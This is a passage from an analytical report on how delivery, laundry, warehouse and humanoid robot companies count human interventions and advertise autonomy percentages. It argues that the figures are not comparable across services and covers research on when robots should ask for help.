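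The total workload has probably still grown. Autonomous distance per month rose 125-fold and deliveries became 17% longer, so the number of deliveries rose about 107-fold. Because interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth, this implies about 13 times as many interventions a month as at launch. That estimate may be too high, because the 56 km could come from a very short first month. *No dilly-dallying here* (Cho, 2025) reports that the service began on Tuesday 25 February 2025 and ran only on weekdays, which leaves four working days in that February. If the robots drove 56 km in those four days, a full month at the same pace would have been about 280 km, and monthly interventions have roughly tripled.

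The count also covers only remote interventions. If an employee walked out to free a robot from a snowdrift, the visit would not raise the number of interventions per delivery, although it would cost far more than remote help.

### From watching every robot to answering calls

At launch, an operator had to watch two or three robots on a screen continuously. Now the system gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. The newspapers differ on what this change achieved. The Korea Times reports, directly after describing faster deliveries, that the company attributed "the gains" to it. 세계일보's *배민 배달로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다* credits it only with raising the number of robots per operator. 변 attributes that increase to the rising autonomous share.

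The new arrangement could lower the intervention count without any change in the robots, because operators who wait for a call don't see most of the robots' hesitations. Operators watching a screen see them all and can step in early, as the users in Olsen and Wood's experiments did.

Suppose that during 100 deliveries the robots get stuck ten times and hesitate another 70 times in situations they would resolve themselves. An operator watching the robots would intervene all 80 times and drive the robot 10 m each time. An operator on call would intervene only the ten times the robots get stuck.

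| | Watching | On call |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per delivery | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Assisted distance in 200 km | 800 m | 100 m |
| Share of distance unassisted | 99.6% | 99.95% |

Interventions fall to one-eighth and the distance share also improves, even though the robots and streets are the same. Most of the 70 early interventions were unnecessary, so ending them saves operator time. But if the robot was making a mistake it had not detected in two of the 70 cases, the watching operator would have prevented both mistakes. The operator on call would not learn of either until something went wrong, yet the absence of those two interventions would count as an improvement.

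The number of robots per operator depends even more directly on whether operators watch the robots or are on call. An operator who has to watch can follow only a few screens, however rarely the robots need help. An operator on call is limited by the number of calls and how long each takes. The two cases from the earlier table show how much of the improvement this could explain. The calculation assumes that one operator covers the whole fleet for 14 hours a day, or 420 hours a month, and that a 100 m intervention takes 90 seconds and a 10 m one takes 30.

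| | 100 m per intervention | 10 m per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Operator busy at today's rate | 3% | 11% |
| Operator busy at eight times that rate | 27% | 89% |
| Mean wait for help at eight times that rate | About 30 seconds | 4 minutes |

In the left-hand column, one person on call could have looked after today's fleet even if the robots needed help as often as they did at launch. The monitoring change would then be enough to explain the whole rise from two or three robots to more than 20. In the right-hand column it would not be enough, because a robot that needed help 13 times per delivery and waited four minutes each time would spend almost an hour waiting. (The waits come from the Erlang C formula with a single operator.)

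The ratio of more than 20 robots per operator also counts robots that are not driving. 변 puts the fleet at 20 robots and The Korea Herald at more than 20, so one operator covers essentially all of them. At an assumed average of 4 km/h, including stops at crossings, 7,056 km takes 1,764 robot-hours. Over 420 hours of service, that averages about four robots under way at once, though more at busy times. The other 16 or so, like the idle cars in Waymo's ratio, rarely need attention.

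Keeping one operator on duty takes more than one employee. If the service runs every day, 14 hours a day comes to 98 hours a week, or about two and a half full-time jobs.

### What the robots may have improved

Technical progress deserves some of the credit along with the new arrangement, because an operator can stop watching only if the system reliably recognises when it needs help. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa's Robotics Lab, told The Korea Times that the company had gradually moved decisions from people to the system. If those decisions include when to cross a road or how to pass a parked van, the robots are doing more by themselves.

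The hardware changed as well. In June 2025, ZDNet Korea's *배민, 차세대 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 8월 투입…운행안전인증 획득* described a new model, due to start work that August, with larger wheels for low kerbs and better handling on slopes. A year later Woowa added a rear camera, better sensors and a faster processor. It also built a system that updates the robots' maps with the construction sites and road conditions they encounter on deliveries. All of these changes could prevent a robot from getting stuck.

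The best evidence for better robots may be the delivery times, because they don't depend on how anyone counts interventions. Between March 2025 and October 2026, deliveries became 17% longer in distance but took 17% less time from dispatch to collection:

change in effective speed = 1.17 ÷ 0.83 = 1.41

A 41% increase would be hard to achieve if the robots still needed help as often and now had to wait for it. But part of the increase has other causes. The 2026 model weighs less than 100 kg, which raises its legal top speed from 10 to 15 km/h. The time also includes the customer's walk to the ground floor, and features such as app alerts and electronic locks may have sped up collection.

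The robots' task has also changed, mostly in ways that should make it harder. At launch, four robots served 300 buildings within 1.5 km and stayed off main roads. By November 2026, more than 20 robots could reach over 6,500 addresses within 2.5 km, according to 세계일보's *배달로봇 ‘딜리’, 엘리베이터 타고 집 앞까지… 배민, 아파트 D2D 배달 추진*. But the robots drive around the same shop every day, so Woowa has had almost two years to learn the local kerbs and crossings. A low intervention rate in Nonhyeon-dong is therefore weak evidence of how often robots would need help in their first month in another neighbourhood.

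Woowa could separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the monitoring by having someone watch a random sample of deliveries, intervene only in danger, and record each time an operator would have stepped in under the old arrangement. If that number has also fallen to one-eighth of its earlier level, the robots have improved by as much as the company's figure suggests.

### Road crossings, lifts and passers-by

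Crossing a road is the most dangerous part of a pavement robot's trip, but it takes up very little of the distance. *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 그보다 더 어려운 ‘사회적 문턱’ 넘기* (김, 2026), an account of a January 2026 delivery in icy weather, describes Dilly as able to use the crosswalk on a nine-lane road. If the lanes are 3 m wide, that crossing is 27 m long, while 0.8% of a 2 km delivery is only 16 m. If Woowa counts remote driving as assisted distance, operators can't be driving the robots across a road like that on every delivery, but an average of 0.8% would allow it on more than half of them.

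Operators could also be supervising every crossing without driving. If an operator approves the crossing and the robot drives itself across, the company might count one intervention but no assisted distance. If the operator just watches, ready to press stop, both counts stay at zero, although a person is paying full attention when a mistake would be worst. An earlier generation of Woowa's robots had some supervision of this kind. Woowa Brothers' *Baemin Introduces an Outdoor Delivery Robot* (2020) says that the robots stopped at crosswalks with many cars, and that "real time control" through a housing complex's video cameras made them safer there. The December figures do not show how much of this supervision remains.

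Share of distance will become an even worse measure when the robots go indoors. Customers now come downstairs to collect their orders, but Woowa plans to start delivering to apartment doors in Seoul in 2027, and the robots would have to get through shared entrances and use lifts. If a robot waited five minutes at a lift for an operator's help, the 99.2% figure would not change, because the robot covers no distance while it waits.

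The actions of people on the street also affect the robots and should be counted separately. Woowa told 김 that Dilly had never caused an accident but that passing vehicles had hit it. Such a collision is not an intervention, although an operator may have to intervene afterwards. Passers-by can also make the figures look better. If a pedestrian lifts a stuck robot over a kerb before it calls for help, the company logs the delivery as autonomous.

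### Starship, Serve and Coco

Starship Technologies, an American delivery robot company, describes its robots as over 99% autonomous. It operates on a much larger scale than Woowa. *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026) reported in August that Starship had passed ten million deliveries and had more than 3,000 robots in about 300 areas of eight countries.

The phrase "over 99% autonomous" has no unit, so it could refer to deliveries or distance. If 99% of deliveries involved no help, people helped with 100,000 of the ten million. If 99% of the distance was autonomous, at an assumed 2 km per delivery, people may have driven the robots for 20 m on every delivery, about the width of a large road. Starship's figure therefore can't be ranked against Woowa's 99.2%, although the two look almost the same. Serve Robotics, which works with Uber Eats in Los Angeles and other US cities, would also need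 to explain the unit of any autonomy percentage and how it treats road crossings.

Coco Robotics, another American company, discusses reliability in terms of orders. *Ground Robots Outperform Drones in Cities*, the research firm Sacra's digest of an interview with two Coco executives, says that food delivery has to be built for "two nines on the way to three", meaning 99% rising to 99.9%. Sacra's *Delivery Reliability Favors Ground Robots* explains that the failures that matter are late, failed or mishandled orders. Hot food has a service window of 15 to 20 minutes, and Coco's example uses a profit of about $1 per order.

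With that profit and an assumed cost of $30 for each failed order, 100 orders earn $69 if one fails and only $7 if three fail. Coco therefore has good reason to measure success by the order, but its success rate does not show how often people help. Remote operators could assist on every delivery, and Coco would still count 100% success if the food arrived hot and on time. A robot that drove the whole way by itself but delivered the food cold would fail by Coco's measure and get a perfect score on Woowa's, which is based on distance.

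Intervention counts omit the time robots spend waiting for help, which can delay deliveries when several robots share an operator. Sacra considers one teleoperator supervising ten or more robots and points out that a single stuck robot can make several other orders late. If one robot takes five minutes to free and two others call for help in the meantime, the intervention count is three, but the customers of the two waiting robots may each lose a third of their delivery window. A company that raises its number of robots per operator should therefore also publish how long robots wait for help. Woowa's average delivery time, about 25 minutes, is too coarse to show these waits.

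## Robots that fold, sort and stock shelves

A delivery company can divide its interventions by kilometres travelled. A robot that folds laundry on a table covers no distance, so its maker has to use another unit, such as folds, garments, loads or hours. The same robot can look almost perfect in one of these units and mediocre in another.

### A correction of 5 to 10 seconds

Weave Robotics, a San Francisco startup, announced its laundry robot, Isaac 0, on 11 February 2026. It has a fixed base, costs $7,999 or $450 a month, and folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes. *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reports that a Weave specialist takes over remotely for 5 to 10 seconds when the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it cannot fix. The specialist controls the robot's arms, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, so this help resembles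 Tesla's remote driving more than Waymo's advice.

Weave says that Isaac 0 "runs autonomously as much as possible" (quoted in Gadget Flow's *Should you spend $7999 for a folding laundry robot?*), which could be true at any intervention rate. The company's numbers come from tests in a laundromat, not in homes. Physical Intelligence (2026), which makes an AI model that Weave uses, published Weave's account of the tests. Weave counted interventions per full laundry load but measured autonomy as a percentage of total time. It reported that adding its data to the model's initial training cut interventions per load by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%.

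Weave's account does not give the number of interventions before or after the cut. Its chart runs from 0 to 20 interventions per load, so the robots needed at most 20 before and at most 10 after. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robots worked autonomously 92% of the time. That figure is not in the text of Weave's account, so RoboHorizon may have read it off a chart.

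If 92% is right, and a laundromat load takes as long as Weave says a home load does, the assisted time is:

assisted time per load = 8% × 30 to 90 minutes = 144 to 432 seconds

That would take 14 to 86 corrections at 5 to 10 seconds each, which is more than the chart's maximum of 10 after the improvement. Ten corrections would have to average at least 14 seconds each. Weave's figure of 5 to 10 seconds may describe a typical correction and leave out a few long ones, or the 92% may come from an earlier version of the model. Even if corrections averaged a minute, the average load would need more than two, so few loads in that laundromat can have been finished without help unless the corrections were concentrated in a minority of loads.

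Ten corrections of ten seconds each would cost 56 cents a load at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. If specialists spend nine tenths of their paid time waiting between corrections, the cost rises to $5.60 a load, or nearly $100 a month for a household that does four loads a week. Sacra's *Weave Robotics* warns that Weave could become a service business with hardware attached if the intervention rate doesn't fall fast enough.

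### Which garments, and who judges the fold

When Weave opened orders, Isaac 0 could fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needed help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, according to New Atlas. It did not accept large blankets or bed sheets. In February, Electronics360 (2026) reported that the robot could not turn clothes the right way out. By June, according to Sacra, it could do this for many items and could also group socks, but it still did not fully support large sheets.

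A robot's intervention rate can rise when it learns to handle more kinds of laundry. Suppose a robot needs help with 1% of T-shirts, then starts accepting pillowcases and needs help with 10% of those. If pillowcases make up a tenth of the items, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.9%, though the robot folds T-shirts as well as before. A company could also lower its rate by excluding an item. The customer would then have to take it out of the pile and fold it by hand, and no count of interventions would include that work.

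Weave's specialists decide when a fold needs correcting. In the laundromat, the company counted the interventions needed to reach "presentable final folds", so a specialist who accepts a crooked sleeve lowers the count, even if the customer refolds the shirt at home. Weave could check its specialists' standard by asking customers how many items they refolded.

Weave launched Isaac 1 in the summer of 2026. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes it as a wheeled, fingerless robot that folds laundry and tidies up. Reece (2026) quotes the Isaac 1 FAQ, in which Weave promises autonomy by default "with teleoperation assistance when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". If Weave keeps that promise, Isaac 1 will complete close to 100% of its tasks however often people help, so its completion rate will be a poor measure of its autonomy.

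Reece, a blogger, argues that a home robot isn't ready until it can work without anyone outside the home. That standard would rule out even a robot that needs one correction a year, which many buyers would probably accept. But his concern about privacy is reasonable, and it makes the length of a correction less important in a home than in a warehouse. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* points out that the specialist who makes a correction sees live images from the customer's home. A customer who minds this will mind it whether it lasts five seconds or ten, so the useful figure for them is the number of times per week that someone looks in. Weave says that specialists for Isaac 0 see only the head and wrist cameras and diagnostic data, and hear no audio.

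1X markets its humanoid robot NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, for folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying. Sacra's *Commercial Laundry as Training Ground* says that 1X still uses remote experts for harder tasks. A rate of help per task would be even harder to interpret for NEO than for Isaac 0, because NEO is meant for a wider range of chores, and picking up one sock and tidying a whole living room could each count as a task.

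### From one garment to a load

Suppose that one garment in 100 needs help and that a load has 30 garments. If the garments are independent, so that trouble with one does not change the odds for the others, the chance that a load needs help is:

1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

The table gives this robot's intervention rate in five units. The assumptions are five folds per garment, one ten-second correction for each garment that needs help, an hour per load and four loads a week.

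| Unit | Share without help |
|---|---|
| Working time | 99.9% |
| Folds | 99.8% |
| Garments | 99% |
| Loads | 74% |
| Weeks | 30% |

A company could truthfully advertise a robot as autonomous 99.9% of the time even if a stranger had to see inside the home to help it in seven weeks out of ten. To finish 99 out of 100 loads without help, the robot would have to improve thirtyfold, needing help with only about one garment in 3,000. That improvement would barely change the advertised percentage.

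Real garments are not independent. A family may wash all its trousers together, or a camera may slip out of position and spoil every fold until someone notices. The average can stay at one garment in 100 while the share of loads that need help changes a lot:

- If one load in ten is difficult, with 10% of its garments needing help, and the other nine never need any, about 9.6% of loads need help.
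- If the robot fails on every garment in one load out of 100 and on none in the rest, 1% of loads need help.
- If no load ever has more than one bad garment, 30% of loads need help.

The independent case, at 26%, is therefore close to the worst possible result for loads. Clustering improves the average but concentrates interventions on certain customers. A household with many pillowcases, for example, might need a specialist for every load. Requests for help could also cluster in time and overwhelm the specialists. Weave updates its robots' software every week, and a faulty update could make robots in many homes request help on the same afternoon, much as the power cut did with Waymo's cars.

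The same ambiguity affects warehouse robots. Ultra, another company that uses Physical Intelligence's model, packs online orders, and a video caption in the same post describes a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy". The caption does not give the unit. If the 96.4% is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes, enough for roughly 100 ten-second corrections. If it is a share of items, and the robot packed the 165 an hour that RoboHorizon reports, people helped with about 48 items over the same eight hours. Ultra says that its staff step in to make sure orders are correct, so at least some of their help is to catch mistakes, not just to free a stuck robot.

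### Figure's package sorting

On 13 May 2026 Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, began a livestream of its robots sorting small packages. It had planned to run for eight hours, but kept going:

- eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* gives the total at 17 hours.
- TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* gives more than 28,000 packages at 24 hours and 50,000 at nearly 40.
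- The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) gives more than 100,000 at 81 hours, without a single human intervention.
- Noqta put the running time at more than 200 hours.

These totals work out to about 1,170 to 1,290 packages an hour, or roughly one every three seconds. The meaning of "without a single human intervention" depends on how Figure treated resets, changes of robot and misplaced packages.

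Figure did not count a reset as an intervention. According to Particle News's summary of the company's claims, the software runs entirely on the robot, nobody controls it remotely, and it triggers an automatic reset if it gets stuck. Excluding resets is reasonable when counting human help, because no human takes part. But a robot that resets itself twice an hour would have the same intervention count, zero, as one that never gets stuck. Their hourly output would also be nearly the same, since two 30-second resets take up only 1.7% of an hour. Reporters who watched earlier streams noticed brief pauses before work resumed.

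The robots could also replace one another. Figure describes a handover system for reliability, and the stream showed three robots at first and later four. A handover lets a robot with a low battery leave without stopping the work, and it would do the same for one with a broken hand. If an employee repaired that robot away from the conveyor, the sorting would continue and viewers might still see a run without intervention. The claim of continuous autonomous work is therefore better supported for the sorting station than for any one robot. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run* attributes the claim to the company, and the coverage does not mention whether anyone serviced a robot between turns.

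Misplaced packages are the largest gap. In *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, an earlier account of similar work, Figure AI says the job often includes turning the shipping label the right way for scanning. A robot can put a package down with the label on the wrong side and carry on. If it did this with 1% of 100,000 packages, someone further down the line in a real warehouse would have to deal with 1,000 of them, but the demonstration would still have had no interventions. Without a definition of failure, TechRepublic's "no reported failures" does not rule out such errors. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* notes that Bloomberg's account of the company's claims gave no failure rates or details of recovery.

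Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, denied that anyone was teleoperating the robots. As evidence, he pointed to a gesture they made every time they turned left for packages. A learned program would plausibly repeat itself in this way, and the gesture counts against a person moving the arms throughout, but it can't rule out an occasional takeover. A log of every command sent to the robots would be better evidence, though even a run with no interventions would leave some uncertainty about the true rate.

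A roboticist quoted by The Machine Herald considered the demonstration more "science project" than commercial proof, but the robots were nearly as fast as a person. Noqta reports that in a ten-hour contest, a Figure intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robots sorted 12,732, or 98.5% as many. If the robots made more errors than the intern, the gap in correctly sorted packages was larger.

### A factory and a shop

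The Chinese company AGIBOT has tested humanoids in two very different workplaces. In one, a tablet factory in Nanchang, its robots worked for more than 64 hours over six days and completed 99.99% of more than 60,000 tasks, TRT Haber's *İnsansı robotlardan tarihi sınav* reports. That would be about six failures. The Turkish broadcaster calls the work uninterrupted, but six full days have 144 hours, so either the robots stopped for more than half that time or the 64 hours cover only part of it.

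In a separate eight-hour shift at the same factory, four robots checked the quality of 310 units an hour with a success rate above 99.9%, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The six-day run had roughly 940 tasks an hour, three times as many. That run may have used more robots, or AGIBOT may have counted several tasks for each tablet. If handling one tablet takes three tasks, a failure rate of 0.01% per task becomes 0.03% per tablet. Both rates are excellent if the company counted all the failures, but a buyer would need to know whether the contract's failure rate is per task or per tablet.

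Xiaomi withheld its robots' output for the eight-hour shift, so outsiders can't make even this rough check. A robot can work for eight hours without help if it works slowly enough or skips difficult items.

The shop was much harder than the factory. In early November 2026, AGIBOT published a challenge in which six of its G2 robots worked for 24 hours in a convenience store in Shanghai. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* gives a breakdown of the 1,730 tasks they completed:

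| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering items | 369 |
| Inspecting and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Four robots performed adequately and two did not. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route, went out of the shop and failed to return to its position. The robot on shelf duty "lacked initiative" in checking and refilling products, and could not keep up with the rate at which the shop sold them. (NDTV takes these details from the Chinese outlet ITHome.)

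The total of 1,730 tasks does not show either failure. Greetings make up 39% of it, and a greeting is much easier than refilling a shelf. Cleaning and shelf work make up another 23%, so if the two unsuccessful robots did most of that work, they added hundreds of tasks to the total used to advertise the test.

An intervention count would probably have included the cleaning robot's failure, since someone presumably had to fetch it. It could easily have missed the shelf robot's failure, because a robot that does too little doesn't get stuck or call for help. Unless a worker fills the shelf instead, nobody intervenes, and the robot could rank as the most autonomous in the shop by that measure.

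### Worken

AGIBOT has proposed a measure that would catch the shelf robot. It introduced Worken, which it defines as "effective intelligent work hours", on 29 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* gives the formula, which in the terms used here is:

Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × (work completed ÷ benchmark for the task)

If a shelf robot worked autonomously for 24 hours but did a third of the benchmark amount, it would earn 8 Worken instead of the 24 it would earn if only hours counted.

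Figure's contest supplies the numbers for a fuller example, with the intern's total as the benchmark. The output ratio is 12,732 ÷ 12,924, or 0.985. If the robots took turns, so that one was active at any moment, ten hours of sorting earn:

1 × 10 × 0.985 = 9.85 Worken

If the company counted all four robots in its team as active but kept one person as the benchmark, the result would be 39.4 Worken for the same packages. To remove the error, the benchmark would have to rise to the output of four people. The choice of person can also change the result. An average worker at the end of a long week might sort fewer packages than an intern in a public contest, and using that worker as the benchmark would raise the robots' score. A fair comparison between companies therefore requires a common definition of "active" and a benchmark set by someone other than the seller.

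Worken does not include the number of interventions. Every hour, one robot might need 30 ten-second corrections and another a single five-minute rescue. Both work autonomously for 55 minutes of the hour, so they have the same Worken if they produce the same output, although over an eight-hour shift the first interrupts a person 240 times and the second eight times. The formula also leaves out the helpers' wages and deducts nothing for damage. A robot that stocks shelves quickly and breaks a few bottles could score higher than a slower one that breaks none, unless the company subtracts the broken bottles from the work completed.

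Because the formula multiplies its terms, a large fleet can also compensate for poor robots. Forty robots working at a tenth of the benchmark score the same as four at the full benchmark, but take up ten times the floor space and probably need far more attention. Dividing Worken by the number of robots would reveal the difference, and publishing it beside interventions per robot-hour would show how much human help the output required.

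### Fifty million boxes

Boston Dynamics publishes a simpler number for Stretch, its warehouse robot for unloading trailers and shipping containers. In December 2026 the company said Stretch robots had autonomously unloaded more than 50 million boxes and were handling about 800,000 cases a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026).

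This is stronger evidence of commercial usefulness than Figure's livestream. The boxes belonged to customers such as DHL, Gap and Maersk, who could stop using the robots if they caused too much trouble. The robots also worked for a long period at many sites, where the company had less control over conditions than it would in its own demonstration. At the current pace, Stretch robots unload as many boxes in about 21 hours as Figure's robots sorted in 81 hours.

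A cumulative total can only rise, even if the robots get worse. At 800,000 boxes a week, a total of 50 million takes more than 62 weeks to reach, so it combines recent work with work done using older software. Weave's totals for Isaac 0 are far smaller but have the same limitation. New Atlas cites more than 2,000 hours of folding since launch and over 1,000 lb of laundry a week, or about 100 loads if each weighs 10 lb.

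The total of 50 million also doesn't show how often warehouse staff helped. Robotics & Automation News writes that automation lets warehouses assign employees to robot operation, so people remain part of the process. "Autonomously unloaded" could include a box that a worker had to pick up off the floor. If one box in 1,000 needed help, staff would step in 800 times a week across the whole fleet. Assuming independence, as with the laundry, a trailer of 1,000 boxes would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of needing at least one intervention. That percentage would be more useful than the 50 million total to a warehouse manager who wants to leave a robot alone with a trailer.

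## Why the figures do not compare across services

Boston Dynamics measures interventions against the number of boxes, Woowa Brothers measures them against distance, and Cruise reported remote sessions per mile. A city or a buyer can't use these figures to rank robots by how little help they need, even if the units were converted. The table shows the main cases side by side.

| Case | Event counted | Exposure | Who starts the help | What the helper may do | Operating conditions | Who checked |
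|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California test filings | Takeovers that the company judged necessary for safety | Test miles | Usually the safety driver or the system | Drive the car | Public roads of the company's choice | Company's own count, filed by law |
| Cruise, 2023 | Remote sessions begun | Miles; share of time | The car | Give route guidance | City streets | Nobody outside Cruise |
| Waymo, 2026 | Requests sent, rate withheld | Miles | The car | Answer questions, suggest paths | Robotaxi service in several cities | No rate to check |
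| Tesla, 2026 | None published | None published | The car or a rider | Advise, and as a last resort drive | Robotaxi service, mostly with a safety operator on board | No rate to check |
| Waymo, power cut | Stops of two minutes or more that needed outside help | One area for 11 hours | The car | Advise or retrieve the car | Streets with failed traffic lights | Company's own log, filed with the regulator |
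| Baemin | Remote interventions; assisted distance | Deliveries; total distance | The system now, a watching operator at launch | Not stated | Pavements within 2.5 km of one shop | Nobody outside Woowa |
| Weave | Remote corrections | Laundry loads; share of time | The specialist, at least for bad folds | Control the arms | A laundromat | Company's own count |
| Figure | Human interventions, reportedly none | Hours; packages | The robot resets itself | Not stated | One conveyor with small packages | Livestream viewers, without a log |

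Each published figure is the company's own count, and no two of them share both an event and an exposure.

### Events, units and tasks

The easiest of these problems to fix is that companies count different events. Cruise's founder said its count included sessions that ended before anyone looked at them, while Weave counted corrections that a specialist made. If both had published the number of requests that a person answered, they would at least have counted the same event.

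Differences in units are harder to resolve, because converting a figure usually requires data that the company has not published, as with Baemin's 99.2% of distance. Comparing Baemin with Weave would also require deciding how many deliveries equal one load of laundry, and there is no correct number.

Even with the same event and the same unit, a harder task produces a higher rate. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such model asked an expert for help at 41.7% of its decision points in one set of tasks and at 66.3% in a set of longer ones, even though the researchers had lowered the success target from 80% to 40% for the longer tasks. If a company describes its operating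 conditions, readers can rule out plainly unfair comparisons, such as between a robot at a conveyor belt and one on an icy street, but there is no scale of difficulty for correcting the rates.

### The cost of asking and the powers of helpers

A robot should ask for help when acting alone would cost more on average than asking:

ask if: chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

Suppose that a request for help costs $0.50 in wages and delay, and that the helper always knows the answer. If a bad fold costs the customer $1 worth of time, a request is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad fold exceeds 50%. If a mistake at a road crossing costs $10,000 on average, a request is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.005%. Two companies with equally good software could therefore publish very different rates, even if both requested help only when it was worthwhile.

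Requesting help also disrupts some services more than others. A folding robot can wait at its table for several minutes without bothering anyone, but a robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance. Interiano wrote that an Aurora driverless truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request got no answer. That protects other drivers but delays the freight, so Aurora has a commercial reason to avoid requests it might not answer quickly.

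Giving remote helpers more authority can also lower the count, just as Tesla's remote driving reduces on-site recoveries. If a badly parked van blocks a robotaxi, an operator who is allowed to drive the car remotely logs one intervention. An assistant who is only allowed to give advice might suggest two paths that fail and then send a recovery crew, for a total of three interventions.

Even if companies counted the same events in the same units and published their operating conditions and what their helpers can do, the figures would not show which robot was more capable, because each company also chooses how sure a robot must be before it acts alone.

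### The rate of asking is a design setting

Suppose two robots run the same software, which gives every decision a doubt score. Both face the same 10,000 decisions, of which 100 would go wrong without help. The robots differ only in the score at which they request help, and we assume for now that the helper is always right.

| | Cautious robot | Bold robot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 500 | 50 |
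| Errors prevented | 90 | 30 |
| Errors left | 10 | 70 |
| Requests that prevented an error | 18% | 60% |
| Decisions made without help | 95% | 99.5% |

The bold robot has a tenth as many interventions as the cautious one but makes seven times as many errors. Its company could truthfully advertise 99.5% autonomy and say that most of its requests were necessary, while critics could truthfully say that the cautious robot wastes its helpers' time on 410 needless questions. A common definition would not fix this, because the two figures already count the same event in the same unit, for the same task and with the same helper.

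In this example, the cautious robot asks 450 more questions and makes 60 fewer errors, or one fewer error for every 7.5 extra questions. At $0.50 a question, the extra caution saves money whenever an error costs more than $3.75.

Helpers make mistakes too, as the assistant in Austin did with the school bus. If a share *h* of all answers is wrong and the robot follows them, the totals become:

errors with the cautious robot = 10 + 500*h*

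errors with the bold robot = 70 + 50*h*

The two are equal when *h* is about 13%. Below that, the cautious robot makes fewer total errors, but if helpers are wrong more often than that, asking them more would make the service worse.

A much better robot can also make 50 requests. Suppose that, without help, new software would go wrong in only 20 of the 10,000 decisions, and that the robot's 50 requests prevent 15 of those errors. The robot then makes five errors, one-fourteenth as many as the bold robot, at the same intervention rate.

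### How researchers set the level of doubt

Much of the recent research on this choice starts from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They worked with robots that use a large language model to plan, and they let the user choose a target success rate, which their method turns into a rule for asking. Their example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method works as follows:

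1. Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect scenarios like those it will meet (400 in the experiments) and label the correct next step in each.
2. The language model lists possible next steps for each scenario, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score.
3. The user picks a target, such as 85%. The method finds the cut-off score that the correct option reaches in about that share of the scenarios.
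4. At work, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees how often a set of options will contain the right one. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the cut-off has to let the correct option through in 341 of them, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. For a target of 95% the number is 381, so the cut-off must be lower. (The researchers also make it slightly stricter to allow for chance in the sample.)

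Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.20, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot acts. If the user changes the target and the cut-off falls to 0.10, both bowls remain and the robot asks, even though the scores are the same.

Ren and colleagues tested a real robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of its tasks and asked for help in 58% of its steps. As an autonomy figure, 58% looks terrible, but a version that never asked for help completed only 38% of its tasks. The figure also depends on the unit, since the robot asked for help in 58% of steps but at least once in 92% of trials.

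Another of their tests comes close to a fair comparison of intervention rates. They kept the target success rate at 85% and changed the language model. Robots using Google's PaLM-2L asked for help in 67% of kitchen scenarios, while GPT-3.5, which they tested without a physical robot, needed help in 86%. Both models planned correctly 87% of the time, so the extra requests reflect a weaker planner. An intervention rate can measure ability when the tasks and the success rate are the same, but companies rarely publish the error rate that goes with it.

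The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the ones used for calibration, people answer faithfully, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Outside a laboratory, a power cut across a city would break the first assumption, and a wrong answer about a school bus would break the second.

Later work tries to apply the idea to robots that must decide continuously. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model's uncertainty about successive pieces of its output to decide when to request help. It found conformal prediction a useful baseline but concluded that models that act over time need methods designed for them.

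Liu and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next action would be from an expert's, then chose the cut-off that met a target success rate with the fewest requests. Raising the target generally led to more requests. They also compared their method with a robot that asked equally often but at random moments:

| Method | Decision points with help | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
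| No help | 0% | 62.8% |
| Help at random moments | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Help when the predictor is in doubt | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Two robots with the same intervention rate had different success rates because one asked for help at better moments. The rate also depended on how much data the researchers used to choose the cut-off for asking. When they increased calibration runs from 50 to 400, help requests fell from 55.1% to 45.9% of decision points, while success stayed at about 72%. A company could report that drop as a gain in autonomy even though its robots completed no more tasks. All of these tests ran in simulation with another trained program as the "expert", so they leave out the delays and lapses of human helpers.

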